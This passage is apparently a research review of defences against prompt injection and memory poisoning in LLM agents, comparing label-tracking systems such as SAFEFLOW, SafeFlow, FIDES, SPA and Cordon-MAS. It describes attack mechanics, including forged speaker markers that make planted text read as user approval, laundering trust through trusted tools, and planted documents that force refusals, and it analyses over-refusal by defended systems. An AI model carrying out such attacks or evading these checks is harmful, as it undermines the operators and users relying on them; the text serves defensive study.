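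Relevant, correct records already in memory give an agent some protection against poisoning. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), they reduced the success rate of planting poisoned records to 25% for GPT-4o-mini. With a Llama model, attack success fell to 0% even when the agent had accepted the poisoned records. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk to an agent with a long history, except on subjects new to that agent.

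When Chu reviewed 116 papers in April 2026, no benchmark covered attacks that carry over between sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) now tests for them by inserting poison into a tool's result during one session, then checking whether the agent carries out the attacker's goal in a later session.

### SAFEFLOW's trust levels

Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, give every user, agent, outside environment and piece of information a number. A lower number means more trusted and more sensitive. Three rules compare the information's level with that of whoever receives it:

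| The information is | Recipient may read it | Recipient may act on it |
|---|---|---|
| At the recipient's level | Yes | Yes |
| Less trusted than the recipient | Yes | Only after verification |
| More trusted than the recipient | No | No |

A single number has to represent both trust and secrecy, which FIDES labels separately. An official dosage table, for example, is highly trustworthy but not secret. A low number would prevent less trusted agents from reading it, and a high number would prevent trusted agents from acting on it without verification.

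A verifier, which is a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tests), can change the levels. It checks whether the content is safe, relevant to the task and connected to the task in the logs. Endorsement therefore depends on a model's judgement, and a false dose on a page about the right drug could meet all three conditions.

In the experiments, the user and the environment both start at level 3 and the agent at level 2, so the agent can't act on a user's request or a web page without verification. Because the starting labels don't distinguish the two, much depends on the verifier's decisions.

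Users, agents and environments can also earn trust through good behaviour. The system keeps a score based on the last 100 operations, and the score must pass a threshold such as 0.98. If the score is the mean of the distribution that Li and colleagues use, and all operations count equally, 49 clean operations are enough, and an attacker could complete them before planting anything.

The main test had 332 scenarios, each with a screenshot, a task and criteria for success and safety. The screenshots contained traps such as deceptive pop-ups. Across ten models, unsafe actions fell from 56–79% to 0%, and correct completions rose from 5–31% to 92–99%. The main results don't show how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from the verifier.

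A second test had 25 scenarios in which two to five agents shared resources, for example by editing the same document. GPT-4.1 completed one scenario without SAFEFLOW and all 25 with it. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to locks and scheduling. The scenarios tested coordination, so they don't show whether a label stays attached when one agent summarises a poisoned page for another.

### SafeFlow's graph of messages and tool calls

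A different system with nearly the same name, *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026), tracks labels between agents directly. It addresses the problem that several harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful one, while an agent that sees only its own step has little reason to object. In the paper's example, one agent reads a configuration file, a second extracts an access token from it, and a third drafts an e-mail containing the token.

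SafeFlow builds a graph of the tasks, messages and tool calls, and copies labels along every link, even when text is summarized or rewritten. It holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole graph. By default it has seven labels: two for sensitive sources, four for risky actions and one for attempts to override the agents' instructions.

| Step | What carries it out |
|---|---|
| Label the user's request | A model, with word patterns and tool data |
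| Divide the request into subtasks | A model |
| Copy labels through the graph | Fixed rules |
| Reconstruct the context of each step | A model |
| Hold back irreversible actions | Fixed rules |
| Check the paths and release or block the actions | Fixed rules |

A model can't remove a label by explaining why a step is harmless, but if it fails to add the label, the fixed rules have nothing to copy.

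The test used 110 harmful tasks from each of four benchmarks. The table gives averages across the benchmarks.

| System | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 69.3% | 95.0% |
| GuardAgent, the best competing defence | 27.5% | 86.5% |
| SafeFlow | 12.7% | 90.6% |

Attack success rose to 22.8% when only three of the seven labels could pass between agents. This is good evidence that carrying labels across agents matters, because the rest of the system stayed the same. Attacks designed to hide the evidence succeeded 21% to 25% of the time, and they worked best when they disguised the tool or its target. SafeFlow also fails if the record of a message is missing, because the path then appears as two unrelated events.

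The default labels cover sensitive data and risky actions, not doubtful facts. A false dose could pass through three agents into a written answer without matching any of these labels. An operator could add a label for facts from untrusted sources and a rule for answers that depend on them, but Dai and colleagues didn't test this.

### Contamination in a chain of four agents

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, measured how far planted content travels when agents pass on their work. Four agents worked in sequence, and only the first received the planted content. The scenarios covered several kinds of contamination, not only false facts. Without checks, these were the numbers of contaminated outputs in 100 runs:

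| Planner | Executor | Specialist | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 47 | 72 | 75 |

The last agent, called a validator, produced contaminated output most often. In 38 of the 78 runs where at least one agent produced contaminated output, the contamination first became visible after the Planner, so a filter on the Planner's output would have found nothing. A label would still have marked that output because the Planner had read the planted content.

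Comparing outputs with known good ones at each boundary between agents reduced contamination of the final output to 0%. Checking for anomalies there instead reduced it to 4%. Both checks contained the contamination without preventing it, since at least one agent was still contaminated in 60 of 100 runs with either check.

The 0% is a best case for such a check, because the reference outputs came from before the attack. An operator answering a new question has no clean answer to compare against. In separate tests on eight models, a fresh model call that hadn't seen the contaminated conversation checked the output without references and reduced contamination by only 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. All four roles in the chain used GPT-4o-mini, so the growth from 40 to 75 may not hold for newer models or a mix of models.

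### SPA's stored results

The invoice attack that Girrens and Wang describe depends on memory, because the agent fetches the invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. Their system, SPA, makes a complete plan for each request before running any tools, and keeps three records of each result:

- the value, such as the account number, which the planning model never sees
- the label, which the software calculates when it checks the plan
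- a description of what the result represents, which the planner writes before any tool runs

On Tuesday, the planner reads the description and writes a plan to retrieve the account number and pay. The software restores Monday's label, finds that the payment tool requires more trusted data, and rejects the plan before any step runs. The attacker can't hide instructions in the description because the planner wrote it without seeing the invoice.

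To test this, Girrens and Wang divided AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests. They planted the attacks once at the start and ran 949 attacked conversations with GPT-5.4 nano.

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 0.6% | 65.9% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, no label checks | 0.3% | 62.5% |
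| Planner sees descriptions only, with label checks | 0.2% | 35.3% |

The 0.2% corresponds to about two runs. AgentDojo counted two runs as successes even though SPA had rejected the plan, so the real figure may be zero.

The attacks almost never worked even without label checks, so the test provides little evidence about how well stored labels prevent delayed attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge this and call for attacks designed for persistent memory. The experiment shows that an agent can reuse results without rereading them. With label checks on, later plans retrieved an available earlier result in 89.9% of the cases that needed one.

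### Who may raise a memory's label

A shared memory also needs rules about who can make an entry trusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) sets each label by the channel through which the data arrived, such as an authenticated user or an approved tool, and never by what the data contains. It then blocks three ways of laundering an entry:

- Paraphrasing doesn't change the label, because the label doesn't depend on the wording.
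- If a trusted tool repeats untrusted input, its output is untrusted too.
- Repeating a claim in many entries doesn't raise its label, because only independent trusted parties can do that.

The main remaining risk is an attacker who fully controls a trusted tool.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows why the rule about tools is necessary. Its memory system gives each source a trust level. When a web page falsely told a coding assistant that a project had moved to a different database, the system ignored the claim. When the same claim came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Passing the original label through the tool brought the success rate back to 0%, though the paper leaves a full implementation to future work. The system also gave a wrong answer when the low-trust source was correcting a real mistake.

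*PerMIT* (2026) is stricter and treats all tool outputs as untrusted when they enter memory. Summaries of untrusted text also stay untrusted. An entry becomes trusted only if enough parties with separate, verified identities endorse it. Like the rule that counts issuers instead of documents, this stops an attacker who controls too few identities, but it doesn't stop honest parties from endorsing a falsehood they believe. *PerMIT* also mentions a test in which information-flow control failed because the setup treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted, which can erase even careful labels on web pages.

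### Labels in the text and labels outside it

A designer can write a label in the text, for example "source: web page", or have the software store it separately. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compares the two approaches in nine coding agents. When a conversation gets too long, these agents have a model summarise it and then continue from the summary. Five first turn the conversation into plain text, with written markers for who said what. The other four record the speaker in a separate field.

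An attacker who controls a file or web page can imitate a written marker to make planted text look like something the user said. In the five agents with written markers, a fake approval entered the summary as the user's instruction 87% to 100% of the time. This never happened in the other four, where the planted text often survived but the summary attributed it to a document.

An instruction in the prompt to ignore such text stopped only 13% to 25% of the fake approvals. A program that compared the summary with the user's real messages caught 77% of them and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. The program could make this comparison because the software still had the original messages, whereas the summarising model had only the text.

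Those attacks forged a label. Xu, Xiao and colleagues studied what happens when a model rewrites the text in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026). In one example, a web page recommends resuming a workflow, and the model saves this as the user's usual workflow. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, 96% to 100% of the stored memories presented outside content as the user's history or as having similar authority. Filters that read the stored text were unreliable because the rewriting had often removed the suspicious wording.

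Their defence stores the source and trust level where the memory-writing model can't change them. For a claim *q* with sources *o*₁ to *o*ₙ,

authority(*q*) ≤ min(authority(*o*₁), …, authority(*o*ₙ)),

unless the platform has recorded a specific approval. This is the join applied to each claim instead of to a whole memory. Before a tool runs, the software matches its arguments, such as an account or web address, to the stored claims. If several claims could match, it uses the least trusted one. Reading a page needs little authority, but a purchase needs the user's recorded confirmation.

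In Xu and colleagues' tests, this check blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed the actions the user had confirmed. They supplied correct records of sources and confirmations, so they showed that paraphrasing can't defeat the rule with correct records. They did not test whether a working platform would always have such records.

Labels stored outside the text therefore survive paraphrase much better, mainly because rewriting a sentence doesn't change a separate record. They can still be lost if the software doesn't link a new text to its sources, as in He's test, where the graph descriptions had no link to the planted documents. Of the risky actions SafeFlow held back, 98.3% still had their original sensitive-data label. This fell to 93.8% when planted text falsely claimed authorisation, probably because models carry out some of the steps.

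An agent also needs a rule for what to do with a labeled claim. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* blocks untrusted memories from triggering consequential actions but doesn't guarantee that answers will be unbiased. If the false dose reaches a written answer, the system shows where the dose came from and leaves the reader to judge it.

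## What the restrictions cost in refused questions, blocked tasks and computing

Labels that persist through every summary and stored memory also build up, so the more an agent reads, the more of its data is untrusted and the more of its actions the policy blocks. Cordon-MAS instead declines questions that it could have answered correctly.

### How one page makes everything untrusted

Suppose that, to answer a question about a pump, a company's assistant retrieves nine pages from the company's manuals and one post from a public forum. The join of nine trusted labels and one untrusted label is untrusted, so the answer is labelled untrusted. It gets that label even if the model took the whole answer from one manual, because the software can't tell which documents the model used. If the assistant saves the answer, any later answer that draws on it is untrusted too.

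Large contexts usually contain some untrusted text. If a tenth of the collection is untrusted and the retriever ignores labels, the chance that ten retrieved documents are all trusted is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. After three such searches in one conversation, the chance that all thirty documents are trusted is about 4%.

More detailed labels don't solve the problem. Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. If A, B and C could have written one file, and B, C and D another, a summary of both gets all four names. These lists can only grow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, uses the term "label explosion" for the end state, in which every item has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

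### Tasks completed by FIDES

FIDES slows this spread by hiding untrusted text in variables. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that FIDES and a basic planner completed without an attack, averaged over the four environments. The model o1, unlike GPT-4o, reasons at length before it answers.

| Planner | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
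| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With policy checks on, FIDES had a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's using GPT-4o, and 16 points higher using o1. With checks off, its extra machinery lowered the completion rate by 23.7 points with GPT-4o and 6.3 points with o1. Costa and colleagues highlight the o1 figure.

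The gains of 8 and 16 points are relative to a basic planner under the same checks. An operator switching from an unprotected agent would see task completion fall from 84% to 50% or 61%. The gap is smaller during an attack, when the unprotected GPT-4o agent completed 72% of tasks and FIDES still completed 50%.

Much of the loss is intentional. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Other failures were the model's mistakes, such as mixing up variable names. In the travel environment, the basic planner scored 73% with GPT-4o, while FIDES scored 41% under the same checks. The policy let most travel tools run on untrusted data, so hiding that data only made the tasks harder.

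A better model can recover only part of the loss. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the tools return. If they don't, a perfect model could always finish the task under FIDES's policy. These tasks make up 95% of the workspace environment, 90% of travel, 57% of Slack and 56% of banking, an average of about 75%. In the remaining tasks, the agent usually has to act on untrusted content it has read.

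Hiding text from an agent can also lead it to decide on less evidence. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the transaction amounts but not the descriptions, so it judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success.

### Newer tests and fewer blocked tasks

Both models in that 2025 evaluation are now well out of date. In August 2026, Girrens and Wang tested SPA on single AgentDojo requests with GPT-5.4 nano, a newer but small model. Turning on label checks cut the completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs stopped at a check, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted data. The checks reduced successful attacks from four in 949 attack runs to zero, a small benefit relative to the drop in completion,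 although the benchmark's attacks may be easier to resist than an adaptive attacker's.

The choice of policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared FIDES's policy with one based on data provenance, using AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under the provenance policy. It completed 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in tool filter, but the filter gives no guarantee.

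An operator can also turn blocked tasks into requests for approval, though these take people's time and attention. The planner that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES uses the labels and policies to choose plans that need fewer approvals. It completed about as many tasks as FIDES or more, and interrupted the user less. Reasoning models handled the restrictions better than models like GPT-4o. *APPA* (2026) uses ordinary software to work out how a blocked call could be allowed, for example by completing a missing step in a workflow or getting approval from someone authorized to give it.

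### Questions that Cordon-MAS refuses

The 60% answer rate that *Cordon-MAS* reports for clean collections is an average over five datasets. The rate was 79% on MS MARCO but only 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. To find where a film's director was born, for example, a system may need one document that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. Each fact might appear only once, so the answer would depend on two claims that no other source supports, which the risk formula treats as a sign of poisoning. The researchers add that the Extractor handles documents independently, so the Auditor and the Gate can't detect that two claims form a chain.

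They measured correctness on three datasets. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were correct gives the share of all questions answered correctly:

| Dataset | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct, all questions | Undefended RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 74% | 86% | 64% | 46% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 78% | 39% | 66% |
| MS MARCO | 79% | 81% | 64% | 67% |
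| Mean | 68% | 82% | 56% | 60% |

The average loss is only four points, but that average includes a gain of 18 points on SciFact and a loss of 27 on Natural Questions. The researchers report totals of 49% with the defence and 53% for undefended RAG. They calculated the 49% by multiplying the answer rate on five datasets by the accuracy on three, and the 53% doesn't match the 60% average for undefended RAG in their table.

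The same paper describes the other 47% of answers given without the defense as silent errors. In the detailed results, 19% of all answers given without it were wrong and 22% were partly correct. Cordon-MAS gave wrong answers to about 3% of all questions.

The researchers conclude that certified claims make answers more reliable. Part of the effect may come from refusing harder questions, which can't be ruled out because they don't report the undefended system's accuracy on the questions Cordon-MAS answered. Refusals can't explain the effect on SciFact, where Cordon-MAS got more questions right in total than the undefended system, but they could explain it on Natural Questions, where Cordon-MAS refused many questions that the undefended system answered correctly.

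These rates also depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. Three rewordings raised the share of clean SciFact questions answered from 14% to 74%, and one of them relaxed the Gate's threshold. The researchers don't report how each change affected attack success, so the extra answers may have come with weaker protection.

Cordon-MAS takes 2.2 times as long as undefended RAG and costs 2.8 times as much. Fifty clean questions took 32 to 48 minutes, or roughly 40 to 60 seconds each. Removing the Gate cut the time for poisoned questions by more than half, but 29% of attacks then succeeded. The researchers suggest processing documents in parallel to save time.

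### When a refusal is better than a wrong answer

Let a correct answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it is better than refusing when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. For a trivia question where a wrong answer does a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good (*c* = 0.25), the threshold is 20%.

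The same values also allow a comparison of the two systems on clean documents, if partly correct answers count as 0. Averaged over the three datasets, Cordon-MAS scores higher when *c* exceeds about 0.27, meaning that a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. On Natural Questions alone, *c* must exceed about 2.5. Cordon-MAS therefore suits a medical reference, where wrong answers do more harm, much better than a general search assistant.

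The value of a refusal also depends on whether the user can get an answer elsewhere. Someone who can phone a pharmacist loses a few minutes, while someone in an emergency may have nobody else to ask. TrustRAG refused clean questions more often than poisoned ones, so its refusals mostly hurt legitimate users.

### Attacks that aim for a refusal

An attacker may want the system not to answer, for example to keep a safety warning from users. A system that refuses whenever sources conflict makes this easier, because the planted text only has to contradict a correct source.

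Cordon-MAS's risk formula shows how this could work. Suppose two genuine documents give the same dose, so each claim has full support and a risk score of 0. An attacker plants two documents with two different false doses. Each genuine claim now has one supporter among three other sources. With an influence of 0.9,

R = 0.9 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.6,

which is in the uncertain range, so the Auditor withholds the claim. Each planted claim has no support, scores 0.9 and fails too. Nothing reaches the Gate, and the user gets no answer. The influence of each genuine claim may be lower than 0.9 because the two back each other up, in which case the attacker would need more documents.

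The published results are consistent with this. On SciFact, Cordon-MAS refused 26% of clean questions, while its Gate blocked 86% of the poisoned questions that remained after the audit. The difference is large, though the two rates may not cover comparable questions. The attack was designed to get a false answer accepted, and *Cordon-MAS* does not test an attack designed to cause refusals.

FIDES did better, with about the same average completion rate with and without injected text, partly because the planner receives a message when a call is blocked and can try another approach. Costa and colleagues note that an attacker might instead try to run up costs by making the agent take extra turns or call expensive tools.

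### Labels only for the inputs that mattered

The most direct way to slow the spread of untrusted labels is to ignore inputs that had no effect on the response. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version. The software looks for a subset of the inputs that yields a response about as good as the full set, then regenerates the response from it. In the pump example, it could answer from the nine manual pages alone and label the result "trusted".

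Siddiqui and colleagues tried two ways of finding the influential inputs, one using retrieval through the prompt and the other using a language model that looks up similar examples. In an agent test, they got a more permissive label than their baseline in more than 85% of cases. In the baseline, the model itself predicted the label, so this figure doesn't measure the improvement over the full join. A more permissive label is also useful only if it is correct.

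This method no longer guarantees that untrusted data had no influence. The model writes the final answer without the forum post, but the software decided what to leave out by comparing answers with and without the post. An attacker could therefore affect which trusted documents remain, and the final label doesn't record this implicit flow. The method also can't help when the forum post is the only source of the answer, because the post is then the influential input.

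*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer screen, and loosens a different rule. The standard planner couldn't react to anything on the screen because the screen's contents were hidden from it, so this version lets the planner see yes-or-no values. That removes the limit on what the planner can learn, since enough repeated questions could reveal everything. The researchers therefore cap each run at 15 steps and the reuse of any one variable at five times.

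### Graded labels and signed sources

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones that estimate how much information an output contains about each input. The pump answer might depend heavily on one manual and hardly at all on the forum. A policy could then allow an action if the estimate for untrusted inputs is below some limit.

The guarantee would then allow a small measured amount of untrusted influence instead of none. Even a small amount can cause harm, as in the example where one false bit was enough to mark two drugs as safe together. The operator would also have to trust the estimate of how much influence there is.

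One way to make the estimate is to remove or alter an input and see how the agent's actions change. This method can miss planted documents that agree with each other. If either of two false pages would lead to the same payment on its own, removing one changes nothing, so each looks harmless when tested separately. Testing every combination would catch this, but ten documents have 1,023 non-empty combinations. The paper also suggests studying the model's internal workings to trace how information moves through it.

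A signature can also justify giving a source a less restrictive label. For instance, a policy could let an agent follow programming instructions signed by a software project's maintainer. The agent would then have no protection against a maintainer who is dishonest, mistaken or hacked, and the paper warns against trusting a source automatically because it is signed. All of these are research proposals that the paper doesn't test.

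### Auditing the agent after it has run

An operator can avoid blocking legitimate tasks altogether by letting the agent run and checking its logs afterwards. Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint for this purpose. It records where outside text entered, including text that passed through memory between sessions, and examines each sensitive tool call in two stages:

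1. It looks for the outside text in the call's arguments. It checks for a unique code added to the source, for shared wording, and for similar meaning, in the whole document and in smaller pieces.
2. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained neutral text.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own. In half of them, outside text influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. A FIDES-style detector missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms, mainly because it treated any path from a source to a sensitive tool as evidence of influence.

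The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block actions before they happen. Also, 40 of its 92 misses came from four agent frameworks in which it flagged nothing, possibly because of how the researchers connected it to them.

NeuroTaint adds about 0.25 seconds per run, none of it while the user waits. But it doesn't prevent attacks, because a false payment has already gone out by the time the audit finds it. It also can't guarantee that every flow gets a label, because it uses similarity scores and a model's assessment to identify influence, and an attacker can write text that falls below the thresholds. The second stage replaces one source at a time, so it could miss two planted pages when either alone is enough to produce the same result.

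Most of the false alarms came from outputs that covered the same subject as an untrusted source or repeated common knowledge. In a RAG system, every good answer resembles the documents retrieved for it, so a similarity-based audit would probably raise more false alarms there.
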